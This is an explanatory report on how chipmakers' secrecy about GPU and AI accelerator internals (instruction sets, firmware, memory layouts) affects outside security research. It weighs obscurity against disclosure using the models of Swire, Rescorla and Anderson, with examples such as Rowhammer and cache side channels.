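# Undocumented GPU and AI accelerator internals as a barrier to security research

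## What chipmakers publish about GPUs and AI accelerators, and what they withhold

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. GPUs were first built to draw images, but the same ability suits neural networks, and they now do much of the computing behind artificial intelligence. An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to run neural networks, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) or Amazon's Trainium. The makers of both publish guides to using their chips, but much less about how the chips work inside.

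Missing documentation matters most to external researchers, who look for security flaws without working for the vendor or having its internal documents. They normally report the flaws they find, which may then get a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. But they often have to start with reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying the product itself. Some people think this obstacle protects the hardware because attackers face it too, while others think it mainly keeps flaws hidden. The effect depends largely on what is secret, which varies by company and by part of the chip.

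### From program to memory chip

A compiler translates programs written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, into an intermediate language called PTX and then into SASS, the machine code that NVIDIA GPUs execute. NVIDIA documents PTX but leaves SASS largely undocumented. This makes it harder for security researchers to check what the compiler changed. For example, if a program overwrites a secret key after using it, the compiler may remove that step as unnecessary, and only the machine code shows whether it did.

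SASS is an instruction set, which is the list of operations a chip's programs can use and their binary encoding. Security researchers want the complete list, the exact effect of each operation on memory, and a way to write programs directly in SASS. They want the last because extra operations added by a compiler would invalidate an experiment that measures a few billionths of a second.

The finished program reaches the chip through the driver, software on the host computer that reserves GPU memory and sends the GPU its work. Part of the driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, with full control of the machine, so a flaw there can compromise everything else on it. A security researcher would check how the driver keeps two users' memory apart and whether anything wipes that memory before the next user gets it.

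Small auxiliary processors inside the chip run vendor-supplied firmware. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, one of these is the GPU System Processor (GSP). It takes over start-up and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the host's CPU, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*. The driver and the GSP communicate through message queues, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver*. A security researcher would want to know which messages the firmware accepts, what it checks before acting on them, and how it handles malformed ones.

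Microarchitecture is the internal design a chip uses to carry out instructions, including its caches, schedulers and memory controllers. Many side channels, which leak information through timing, power use or another by-product of computation, start at this layer. For example, if two customers share a cache (a small, fast store for recently used data), one can time its own memory reads and learn from the slow ones which parts of the cache the other has been using. To judge how serious this leak is, a researcher has to know the cache's size, who shares it and which data it discards first. When manuals don't include these details, researchers write microbenchmarks, small programs that reveal one hidden hardware property through a measurement, usually of time.

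Accelerator makers usually buy their memory chips from other companies. Amazon used Samsung memory in Trainium2 and chose SK Hynix and Micron for Trainium3, according to *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025). This type of memory stores bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. Rowhammer is a fault in which rapid access to one row flips bits in neighbouring rows, which sometimes lets an attacker change data without permission to write it.

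Memory makers defend against bit flips with target row refresh, a mitigation inside the memory chip that refreshes rows at risk. Many systems also add error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let memory detect or repair flipped bits. A common form repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but more flips at once can get past it. Researchers want to know which addresses lie in neighbouring rows, how often the memory refreshes those rows, and what target row refresh does. This information is split between the accelerator's maker and the memory maker.

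Confidential computing is hardware protection meant to keep a customer's data secret from other users and from whoever runs the machine, such as a cloud company or one of its administrators. NVIDIA offers it on GPUs, and in November 2026 TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* covered the TPU 8tx, Google's first TPU system with this protection.

Confidential computing depends on attestation, in which a chip signs a report proving its identity and which software it has loaded. The customer checks the report before sending data. A valid report establishes which firmware version is running, but that version may still contain a mistake, and a customer without the source code has little chance of finding it.

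### Vendor by vendor

| Hardware | Instruction set | Driver and other software | Firmware | Who can get the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs | PTX documented; for SASS, operation names with a few words each | Kernel driver open source; user-space driver closed | Signed binary files | Anyone, by purchase |
| AMD GPUs | Full manuals and machine-readable encodings | Linux driver open source | Closed binaries; an overview document for one scheduler | Anyone, by purchase |
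| Intel GPUs | Manuals up to the Alchemist generation, none for Battlemage | Linux driver open source | Signed binary files | Anyone, by purchase |
| Google TPU | No public manual | Some serving software open source | Undocumented | Cloud customers; a few buyers since 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium | Operations documented for programmers, but not their encoding | Kernel driver source public; more of the software due to open | Undocumented | Cloud customers; direct sales from late 2027 |
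| Apple Neural Engine | None public | No public driver interface; documented access through Apple's Core ML | Undocumented, but unencrypted | Anyone who buys a recent iPhone, iPad or Mac |

NVIDIA has opened some layers of its GPUs and not others. Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources* lists the material that contributors to Mesa, an open-source graphics project, use to write their own driver for NVIDIA hardware. The official material includes the PTX manual, architecture white papers and files that describe the GPU's command registers. The list also includes SASS encodings that outsiders have reconstructed for successive GPU generations. Some details that are missing from the public documentation, such as how long certain instructions take, are in documents that NVIDIA gave to the software company Red Hat under a non-disclosure agreement. Contributors without such an agreement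 have to ask one of two developers on the project's chat channel.

NVIDIA's official reference for SASS is *CUDA Binary Utilities*. Its table for the Turing generation gives the operations CCTL and CCTLL the same description, "Cache Control". NVIDIA does not specify there which cache each one controls, or how, though side-channel researchers need such details. NVIDIA also supplies a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable text. *Decoding CUDA Binary*, a 2019 paper by Hayes, Hua and colleagues, reported that NVIDIA offered no assembler to do the reverse, so researchers had to build one before they could write SASS.

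NVIDIA released the first open-source version of its kernel driver in May 2022 and now publishes the source code with every release. Blackwell and later GPUs work only with the open version, as does Confidential Computing. But the user-space part of the driver remains closed, and it is the same whether the kernel driver is open or closed. The open driver also launched with the same firmware as its closed predecessor.

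Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* put the GSP firmware files for three generations of consumer GPUs at 62 megabytes, compared with 80 megabytes for all of AMD's GPU firmware over more than a decade. File size is a crude measure of how much code there is to examine. But outsiders cannot read the source code for the tasks that moved from the driver to the GSP, so the open driver reveals less than it would if it still handled them.

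AMD publishes the most about its instruction sets. Its manuals go back to the R600, a GPU from 2006, and it also publishes the encodings as machine-readable files for every generation of its data-centre AI chips from the MI100 to the MI350. Readers must accept a legal agreement before opening the newest manual, the *CDNA4 Instruction Set Architecture Reference Guide* (2025). AMD's contributions to public compilers reveal more. Chips and Cheese's *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves* analyses the MI455X chip's instructions from compiler code alone.

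AMD is less open about its firmware. The start-up Tiny Corp complained publicly about problems with the scheduler firmware on one of AMD's graphics cards. AMD responded in May 2024 by publishing a document about the firmware, according to Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation*. AMD describes the document as an introduction, not a programming guide. It had also promised the source code, which was still in internal review at the time.

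A vendor that documents its GPUs can stop doing so, as Intel did after its Alchemist generation. Its older reference manuals cover instructions, registers and data structures in many volumes, and Intel's *Open-Source Programmer's Reference Manual* (2023) extended the series to Alchemist. Intel has published no manual for the next generation, Battlemage. A user called foa asked about one on Intel's support forum, and more than a year later another user, who wanted the manual for research, asked again. An Intel employee replied that the company had no such documentation available and no expected date for it.

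Google describes its TPUs in the terms a buyer would use. Writing as Google staff in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) name scalability, reliability and efficiency as the aims of the design. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* relays Google's specifications for the TPU 8t, which include 216 gigabytes of main memory, 128 megabytes of on-chip memory and up to 9,600 chips in one system. A customer can use these numbers to work out whether a model will fit, but a researcher cannot use them to work out how the chip assigns addresses to rows of memory, or what one customer's program could observe of another's.

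Amazon now publishes more about its AI chips than it used to. The Next Platform's *How AWS Can Undercut Nvidia With Homegrown AI Compute Engines* noted that Amazon published neither memory sizes nor clock speeds for the first Inferentia, an earlier AI chip. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, written for people who program the chip at a low level, gives the clock speed of each main compute engine, the sizes of both on-chip memories (32 and 2 mebibytes per core) and the layout that data must have before a matrix multiplication. Amazon also publishes the source code of its kernel driver.

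The guide still has gaps relevant to security research. Four of the hardware features it describes are not yet supported in the public programming interface. One of them sets priorities among data transfers that compete for bandwidth, and competition for a shared resource is a well-known source of timing leaks. AWS also does not publish the rule that determines when the hardware automatically rearranges a matrix in the background, although a program's timing will depend on it.

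Apple publishes the least. Its Neural Engine, the part of its chips that runs neural networks, has no public instruction set or driver interface (Bryngelson, 2026, *Apple Neural Engine*). The only route to the engine that Apple documents is its Core ML framework, and it documents that only lightly. An application can use Core ML to hint at where the work should run, but it has no documented way to confirm that the engine did the computation. Bryngelson found that an ordinary program can also bypass Core ML and reach the engine directly, though Apple does not document that route. Most of what outsiders know about the engine comes from reverse engineering.

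### Undocumented, sealed or unavailable

People call all of this hardware "closed", but the word covers different obstacles, and a researcher gets around them in different ways.

Vendors leave some hardware undocumented, but anyone who has the chip can learn how it behaves by running experiments on it. This is true of SASS and most microarchitecture. Missing documentation increases the time, skill and money needed for an attack (the work factor), and does the same for defensive research.

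A harder problem is that researchers often cannot inspect firmware. A signature lets the chip reject any firmware that the vendor did not approve. Every Intel GPU firmware file must contain a header, the code and a signature made with RSA, a widely used signature method, according to *Firmware* in the Linux kernel documentation. A researcher may be able to read signed code slowly with a disassembler, but cannot run an altered copy, such as one that logs its own steps. Encryption prevents the reading as well. The firmware for Apple's engine is undocumented but not encrypted, so Bryngelson could study the code directly.

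Other hardware is not for sale. Someone who rents a chip from a cloud company can measure a good deal by running programs on it, but cannot attach a probe to the power supply, load different firmware or take control of the host computer. They must also follow the company's terms of use. Until recently, every outsider who wanted to study a data-centre TPU or a Trainium chip faced these limits.

Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, though Google did not name the customers and keeps most of the chips for itself. Amazon plans to sell Trainium directly from late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers*. These sales probably won't help academic researchers soon, because the early buyers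 are organisations with data centres and the current TPUs need water cooling. For now, a university laboratory cannot buy a TPU and take it apart as it can a Mac.

### Commercial reasons for secrecy

Vendors rarely explain why they withhold something, so the motives have to come from their behaviour and from people who watch the industry.

NVIDIA's most important reason for withholding documentation is probably the freedom to redesign its chips. CPU makers have to keep supporting old instructions so that old programs run on new chips. GPU makers avoid this by requiring customers to program at a higher level, as XPU.pub's *Researchers Reveal GPU Architecture's Warped World* observes. Hayes and colleagues found that NVIDIA's instruction set changes about once per generation. If customers wrote their programs in SASS, every change would break something. This explains why NVIDIA would not promise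 to keep SASS stable, but it is a weaker reason for not describing it, since AMD publishes a new manual for each generation without committing to anything further.

Competition gives chipmakers reasons both to withhold details and to publish them. A clever scheduler or cache design is part of what the customer pays for, and a detailed description would help rivals copy it. But a company that trails the market leader needs outside programmers. Patel and colleagues argue that NVIDIA owes its position largely to the millions of external developers who build on CUDA, and that Amazon has learned from this. They reported in December 2025 that Amazon plans to open-source its low-level compiler, its main libraries and, later, its compiler for whole models. The need for outside programmers would also explain why AMD publishes manuals, but not why Intel, which has a small share of the market, publishes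 none for its newer GPUs.

A vendor may also lack the right to publish some details of its own chip. Trainium3 contains high-speed connection circuits that Amazon licenses from Synopsys, and Alchip did the physical design. Such contracts usually restrict what the buyer may disclose, so even a willing vendor would have to omit some details.

Finally, documentation costs money. According to Phoronix's *AMD Publishes RDNA 3.5 ISA Documentation*, AMD has cut back on other manuals to put the effort into its open-source driver, which serves as a working reference instead. AMD's code also has to pass legal and technical review before release, and according to Phoronix's *Updated AMD GPU Firmware Blobs Land In Linux-Firmware.Git*, the company began submitting smaller pieces because they clear review faster. Intel has not explained its missing manual, but the cause may be similar.

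## The case that secrecy protects the hardware

Besides the commercial reasons, vendors have a security argument for withholding documentation. An attacker who wants to flip bits in a GPU's memory first has to learn how the chip lays that memory out. Without a manual this takes extra work, and some attackers will give up or pick an easier target. The vendor's own testers have the design documents, so secrecy doesn't slow them down. The vendor often can't patch a flaw in the silicon, so once attackers find one, they can keep using it for as long as the chips stay in service. On this view, it is better for such a flaw to stay hidden than for an outsider to find it.

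### Support from standards bodies and chipmakers

The clearest official support comes from the certification of smartcards, the small secure chips in bank cards and passports. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) scores the difficulty of an attack by the time, expertise, equipment, access to the product and knowledge of its design that the attack requires. An attack that requires secret design details therefore counts as harder. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) brings the same method into the European Union's certification scheme. PSA Certified (2025), a scheme for chips in connected devices, also counts knowledge of the product.

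The smartcard rules score finding an attack separately from carrying it out, because a published script can make the second step much easier. A secret design mainly makes the first step harder. Smartcard makers also treat secrecy as one protection among many. *JCOP Security Countermeasures*, from the chipmaker NXP, lists "hard to reverse engineer circuitry" alongside tamper sensors, memory encryption and about a dozen other hardware defences.

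Intel has rejected the argument for at least some of its own code. After the start-up code for its Alder Lake processors leaked in 2022, Intel told Tom's Hardware that "we do not rely on obfuscation of information as a security measure" (*Intel Confirms Alder Lake BIOS Source Code Leak, New Details Emerge*). Intel had an obvious reason to play down the leak, and the code was for CPUs, but the statement would make it hard for Intel to defend its missing GPU manuals on security grounds.

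In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), the law professor Peter Swire distinguishes two motives for secrecy, which are to avoid helping attackers and to avoid helping competitors. The known reasons for secrecy about GPUs are mostly competitive or practical, so the security case has to come largely from general theory. The two motives can overlap in law. *Cyber Vulnerabilities as Trade Secrets*, an essay in the *Virginia Law Review*'s online edition, points out that the definition of a trade secret doesn't exclude vulnerabilities.

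### How a higher work factor deters attackers

Secrecy can deter an attacker without making the attack impossible. Suppose an attacker expects to gain G, the payoff multiplied by the chance of success. The attack costs c with full documentation, and reverse engineering adds r to that cost. An attacker who cares only about money goes ahead if G is greater than c + r. Secrecy therefore changes the decision only for attackers whose expected gain lies between c and c + r.

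In this invented example, the attack costs $50,000 with documentation and reverse engineering adds $200,000.

| Attacker (invented figures) | Expected gain | Profit with documentation | Profit without documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal who wants to steal one small company's data | $100,000 | $50,000 | −$150,000 |
| Group that wants to steal a valuable AI model | $5,000,000 | $4,950,000 | $4,750,000 |

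The criminal gives up, while the group loses 4% of its profit and continues. Secrecy helps here if most attackers resemble the criminal, but much less if a few attackers like the group cause most of the damage.

The added cost is also easy to share. If ten such criminals split the reverse engineering, each pays $20,000 and can expect a profit of $30,000. If somebody publishes the results, the added cost falls almost to zero for everyone.

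An attacker's skill matters as well as their budget. Cryptographers usually assume that attackers have limited computing power but can think of any method. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011) explores models in which attackers also have limited ability to reason and write programs. If real attackers have these limits, a design that is hard to understand gives some protection, though it is difficult to measure how much.

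The same extra $200,000 also deters external researchers. Someone who would spend $50,000 to earn a $60,000 bug bounty (a vendor's reward for reporting a flaw) will not spend $250,000. People who favour secrecy can accept losing their work if the vendor's own testers, who don't pay the extra cost, would find most of the same flaws.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Swire accepted the rule for ciphers and, in a 2004 post to the Full Disclosure mailing list, asked how far it applies to other kinds of security. His paper *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) starts from how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

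| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: publish |

A GPU's place in this table depends partly on who has to defend it. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many users, no way to inform only the friendly ones, and nobody who can order them all to improve their defences. Retail GPUs fit this description, but in the cloud a vendor can privately warn a few large operators, who can change thousands of machines at once.

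The rest of the model explains why secrecy is most useful when each attack is like a first attack. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire used the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives or watches will walk around it next time.

Someone who owns a retail GPU can attack it thousands of times in private, and can buy another if it breaks. A cloud customer pays for every hour of testing, and the operator can watch for unusual activity and close the account. In a 2004 reply to Swire, the security researcher Dave Aitel objected that the model used "attack" for both studying a program and breaking into someone else's machine. Researchers normally study their own copy, which they control completely. Swire answered that they can't do this when the software runs only on someone else's system.

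Swire's exception fits TPUs and Trainium, because almost everyone has to rent them. It fits NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs much less well, because an attacker can buy one, practise on it, and rent cloud time only for the real attack. A consumer card is a cheaper substitute, although it often uses a different type of memory. The attacker still can't practise at home on the operator's own setup, such as how it assigns customers to machines.

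The value of secrecy also depends on how much attackers learn from each attempt. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which can record a trespasser many times without revealing where it is. Most secrets about a GPU's microarchitecture are like the pit, because an attacker who runs a timing program gets the result immediately, on a retail card or in the cloud. A cloud operator's monitoring is like the camera, since a customer may lose their account and never learn which action raised the alarm.

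Defenders can easily misjudge how much attackers learn. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security writer Adam Shostack warned that a defender who underestimates this learning will make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed in a comment that it is often hard to estimate. A chipmaker has the same problem, because it can't see the experiments people run on cards they have bought.

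Once one attacker has learned something, others may learn it too. All GPUs of one model share a design, so a reconstructed instruction set or cache layout is useful against every copy, at home or in the cloud. Some attacks, such as Rowhammer, transfer less well, because the weak memory cells differ from chip to chip and an attacker has to repeat part of the search on each target. Swire also heard from network security experts that knowledge often spreads slowly, because many attackers follow a script and can't repair it when a step fails. But Swire makes an exception for determined and well-funded opponents, who should be presumed to know about any flaw the defender knows about.

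Finally, a defender who can change the system can make what attackers have learned useless. Cloud operators can update firmware on all their machines or stop putting two customers on the same GPU. Retail owners have to install updates themselves, and many will do it late or never. Neither group can change the silicon. NVIDIA's regular changes to its instruction set make some of what attackers know obsolete, but they also force external researchers to start again.

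Under Swire's model, a cloud operator has good reason to hide how it detects abuse, but a chipmaker has much less reason to hide the instruction set of a card that anyone can buy.

### Rescorla's argument that finding flaws may not pay

The security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned whether looking for flaws reduces harm. His paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compares what happens when a researcher reports a flaw with what happens when the researcher keeps quiet.

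If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a fix and a description. Attackers learn about the flaw, and many users are slow to install the fix, so some break-ins follow. Rescorla calls their cost C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no harm, because an attacker may never find the same flaw. But if one does, there is first a period of private attacks, with cost C_priv, and then the flaw becomes public anyway. With p_r as the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, reporting reduces the expected cost only if

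p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

As a made-up example, suppose private attacks would cost $2.5 million and public ones $10 million. Reporting a flaw would then save money on average only if the chance of rediscovery were above 80%.

Rescorla tried to estimate the chance that two people find the same flaw, using a public index of software vulnerabilities. If researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws, they would find fewer as a program got older. He found no clear decline in four operating system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year in which programmers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The supply of flaws might therefore be so large that two people rarely find the same one.

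Rescorla also considered a case more favourable to reporting, in which attackers eventually find every flaw and half are found within roughly three years. Later harm still counts for less than harm today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher. He thought that unlikely, because heavy use of a flaw soon alerts its victims and most of the harm comes after publication.

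The argument for keeping flaws secret also applies to documentation. Manuals help external researchers find more flaws, and if attackers would rarely have found those flaws themselves, publishing the flaws causes harm that keeping the manuals secret would have prevented.

The weak point in this argument is the claim that rediscovery is unlikely. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a cryptography mailing list that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. Cramer (2004), on the Bugtraq mailing list, also criticised inferring a low chance of rediscovery from a large number of undiscovered bugs.

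For GPUs, the chance of rediscovery probably varies with the flaw. When a researcher tries a well-known CPU attack on a GPU, rediscovery seems likely because any attacker could get the idea from the same published papers. Rescorla's argument better fits an obscure mistake in firmware that few people can read. His data are from 2003 and cover ordinary software, not chips. He limits his conclusion to new examples of known types of flaw and allows that research into new types may be worthwhile. Showing for the first time that a type of attack works on GPUs is arguably closer to research into new types.

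### Flaws that nobody can patch

Rescorla's calculation makes a weaker case for disclosure when the flaw is in silicon. He notes that faster patching would reduce the harm from publishing a flaw. A firmware or driver update can sometimes work around a hardware flaw, but otherwise the affected chips stay vulnerable until their owners replace them. If this raised the cost of public attacks in the earlier example from $10 million to $40 million, reporting would be worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery were above 94%.

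Delaying attackers is also more useful for hardware. If attackers would need eight years to find a flaw and owners retire the chips after six, secrecy prevents all harm from the flaw in those chips. Swire describes a similar exception to the case for openness when defenders have already fixed everything they can, because disclosing the remaining flaw then helps attackers without improving the defence.

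But private attacks can also last longer when there is no patch. If their cost rises fourfold as well, to $10 million, the required chance of rediscovery drops back to 80%. That threshold could fall further for side channels, because an attacker who only measures timing may leave few traces, and victims may not notice for years. Rescorla's expectation that attacks quickly expose themselves is much less reliable for such attacks.

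Swire's exception is also narrower than it seems, because customers who know about an unpatchable flaw can still stop sharing GPUs with strangers or move sensitive work elsewhere. A vendor that knows about the flaw can also correct it in the next generation. Otherwise, it may copy the same circuit into the next chip, and retiring the old one would not end the risk.

The case for secrecy therefore depends heavily on the vendor's own testers. If they find a flaw before production, the vendor can fix it without telling attackers anything. If they find it later, the vendor can quietly correct the next chip or include a workaround in a routine firmware update. Rescorla accepts that quiet fixes might make looking for flaws worthwhile, but he doubts that the fixes stay quiet, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Encrypted firmware makes that comparison harder,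 but it also makes it harder for customers to check whether the vendor fixed the flaw.

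## The case that secrecy mainly hides flaws

Critics of secrecy accept that it slows attackers, but they argue that it also slows the people who would report flaws, and that vendors have little reason to look for flaws nobody else can find. The earliest version of this argument was about military ciphers.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and open design

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher system. The second was that the system must not need secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "system" he meant the material parts, such as tables, codebooks and machines, which so many people would carry that the army could lose them in any battle. The key was different because officers could memorise it and change it. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) draws the general lesson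 that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

By that standard, the internal design of a retail GPU is a poor secret, because every buyer owns a copy and the vendor can't change the silicon after the sale.

Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), as the principle of open design. They wrote that protection should depend on keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance. Many reviewers can then examine the design without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check that it is good enough. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), a set of university lecture slides, reproduces their page on the principle.

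Neither principle obliges a company to publish every design. Kerckhoffs wanted a system that would stay secure if the enemy obtained its design, which doesn't require the army to publish it. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote more bluntly that "the design should not be secret," but acknowledged in a footnote that people used to military security disagreed. Some of these people accepted that protection shouldn't depend on ignorance, but still wanted a secret design because it could make attacks more expensive and increase the attacker's risk of being caught.

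That footnote contains the best reply to both principles. As in Swire's model, though, the reply applies better to rented TPUs than to graphics cards that anyone can study at home.

A chipmaker can therefore withhold its manuals and still follow Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as its chips would stay secure if the manuals leaked. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a chip meets that condition. The evidence on target row refresh, the Rowhammer defence inside memory chips, is discouraging, because researchers defeated it by automated trial and error without knowing its design, as *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) notes. In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents against seven Rowhammer defences that were too weak. The agents succeeded however much of the design the researchers withheld. This suggests that secrecy doesn't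 protect a weak defence, but it is little evidence of what secrecy adds to a sound one.

Some defences don't rely on secrecy. The designers of Sigries, a Rowhammer defence already in production use, assumed attackers would know its algorithm and settings. *From Fleet to Lab* proposes an alternative that gives a firm guarantee with less than two-thirds of the storage. In *AutoPRAC*, Qu and Saileshwar (2026) find attacks on defences built to a published memory specification by using model checkers, programs that search through a design's possible states. Outsiders need access to a design to check it this way.

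### Anderson's equivalence argument

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that openness makes no difference to long-run security under ideal conditions. He started from reliability growth models, which predict how often a program will fail after a given amount of testing.

Testers find the obvious bugs first. A bug that appears every ten minutes won't last long, while one that appears once in a million hours will probably survive. The chance that bug i has escaped after t hours of testing is e^(−Eᵢt), where Eᵢ is the rate at which that bug shows up. When a program has many bugs with widely varying rates, the overall failure rate falls much more slowly than this:

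E ≈ K/t

After testing for time t, the average time to the next failure is t/K, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Doubling the testing therefore doubles the average time to the next failure. For security, a failure means that someone finds a usable flaw.

Suppose that, with full documentation, finding a flaw that defenders missed takes about as long as they spent testing. If defenders test a chip for 10,000 hours, an attacker with the same documentation then needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. Now suppose that neither side ever had the documentation, and that this makes every flaw five times harder to find. The defenders' 10,000 hours achieve only as much as 2,000 hours with documentation, so they leave more flaws behind. An attacker with documentation would need about 2,000 hours to find one, but without it the search takes five times as long, which is again about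 10,000 hours.

Anderson calls the slowdown λ, and it cancels out whatever its size. In a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, he lists the assumptions: there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent and identically distributed, people discover them at random, and someone fixes each bug as soon as it is found. He doesn't claim that real systems meet these conditions. The result is useful because it shows which differences between open and closed systems matter.

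A GPU vendor's own testers always have the documents, even when outsiders do not. Anderson considered this imbalance for ordinary software and thought that tens of thousands of outside testers would soon outweigh a few dozen insiders, even if λ were 100. That is much less likely for GPUs because, although millions of people use them, ordinary use rarely exposes a timing leak and few outsiders test for one.

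A small extension of Anderson's model shows the effect. Suppose testing takes λ times as long without documentation, and the vendor tests for V hours with it while outsiders test for S hours without it. Their combined testing equals V + S/λ documented hours, so an attacker without documentation needs λV + S hours to find a flaw. If the vendor publishes the documentation, outsiders may increase their testing to P hours, and any attacker then needs V + P hours. Publishing therefore makes the job harder for an attacker who would otherwise lack documentation only if it attracts more than (λ − 1)V extra hours of outside testing.

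In this invented example, λ is 5, the vendor tests for 10,000 hours, and outsiders test for 5,000 hours without documentation or 20,000 hours with it.

| Hours needed to find a flaw | Design kept secret | Design published |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker who doesn't know the secret design | 55,000 | 30,000 |
| Attacker who has stolen or already reconstructed it | 11,000 | 30,000 |

Secrecy nearly doubles the work for an ordinary attacker. But it cuts the work by almost two-thirds for an attacker who already has the design, because outside testers have found fewer flaws.

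The vendor's testers may also find fewer flaws per hour than this example assumes. Anderson observes that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than competitors, or students who want to build a reputation. Openness could also improve the original design, since engineers may work more carefully when they expect strangers to read it.

Finding one flaw in a GPU probably makes others easier to find, because once somebody shows that a type of attack works, others know where to look. Anderson's example is the cryptographic processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. They were in service for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry took an interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. A lack of known flaws may therefore mean only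 that nobody has looked, which is a serious concern for little-studied accelerators.

Other departures from the model favour secrecy. Nobody can fix a flaw in silicon as soon as they find it, so testing after release removes fewer flaws than the model predicts. The formula also describes a system after long testing, while GPU designs keep changing. When researchers publish a new type of attack on CPUs, checking an undocumented GPU for the same weakness takes longer than checking a documented one, which may be quick. The delay gives the vendor time to respond if its own staff are already looking.

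Even extensive outside testing may achieve little if flaws are plentiful. In Anderson's extreme case, a system has a million bugs and each takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours, but a defender who works for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of finding that same bug first. This supports Rescorla's doubts about the value of looking for flaws, whether or not the design is public.

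### The case for transparent memory chips

The argument for publication is more specific for memory, because customers could use the missing details to build their own defences. *A Case for Transparent Reliability in DRAM Systems* (Minesh Patel, Taha Shahroodi and colleagues, 2022) presents this argument for DRAM, the main memory in most computers. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, specifies how a memory chip must behave from the outside, and manufacturers publish little beyond what it requires.

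A system can defend against Rowhammer by detecting heavy use of one memory row and refreshing the neighbouring rows. Its designer needs to know how many accesses it takes to flip a bit, how many rows away the disturbance reaches, and which addresses are physically close together. Refreshing all the memory more often requires knowing only the number of accesses, but it slows the system and uses more power. Manufacturers don't officially provide any of this information.

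Saroiu, Wolman and Cojocar (2022), in *The Price of Secrecy*, explain from Microsoft's side what happens when a customer doesn't know the layout of a memory chip. The memory controller, which sends commands to the memory, can't determine whether two heavily accessed rows share a neighbour. It has to act after half as many accesses in case they do, which wastes refreshes. Other researchers had proposed a command for the memory chip to refresh the right rows itself, so that the layout could stay secret. But those refreshes slightly disturb rows further away, and the controller can't count disturbances in rows it can't identify, so an attacker could use the defence itself to flip bits.

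Minesh Patel and colleagues propose that manufacturers start by voluntarily publishing design details, test methods or test results, while researchers pool their existing findings in a public database. Later, JEDEC could write the information into its standards. In a 2024 follow-up, *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems*, much the same group calls this "limited information transparency" and argues that it would leave manufacturers' trade secrets intact.

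Saroiu and colleagues report that manufacturers worry competitors might learn from published layouts and customers might use them to compare products. The researchers reply that competitors can already recover a layout with a tester costing several thousand dollars, and they doubt that customers would choose memory this way. The second answer is less convincing. In the researchers' own tests, with the built-in defences turned off, the newest modules from three manufacturers started to flip bits after 6,000 to 13,000 rounds of repeated access. Three modules are too few to rank the manufacturers, but a buyer worried about Rowhammer would want to know about such a difference.

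The best security objection to publishing is that attackers need the same facts. On this view, if outsiders can recover the layout anyway, customers could too, and publication would only save attackers the work. But it may not save them much. *ρHammer* (2025) reports recovering, within 10 seconds, the undocumented rules by which recent Intel CPUs assign addresses to memory, though those rules are only part of what an attacker needs.

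Defenders also need more accurate information than attackers do. An attacker needs only one vulnerable spot, so a map of the memory rows with a few mistakes may be good enough, but a defence based on that map will leave some rows unprotected. Manufacturers move faulty rows to spare locations, and Minesh Patel and colleagues warn that existing techniques may not reveal where they went. Official information would therefore help a careful defender more than an attacker.

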